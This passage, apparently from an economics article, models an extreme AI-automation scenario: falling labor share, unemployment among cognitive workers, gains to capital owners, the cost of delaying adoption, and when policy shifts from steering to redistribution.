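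In the extreme scenario, the labor share falls from 60% to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The State of AI reports, from the paper's tables, that total pay is about what it would have been without AI, while the income of capital owners is 81% higher. The 1.9 points in the table are probably far too optimistic for this scenario, because moderate taxes would no longer make people cheaper than machines. Slowing adoption would also be expensive. With the economy growing by 15% a year, a two-month delay would leave output about 2.5% lower for as long as the delay lasted. But unless the government was already sharing the gains with workers, they would have little reason to object, because total pay would be no higher than without AI. At that speed, the economy is probably past the threshold at which Korinek and Stiglitz would switch from steering to redistribution.
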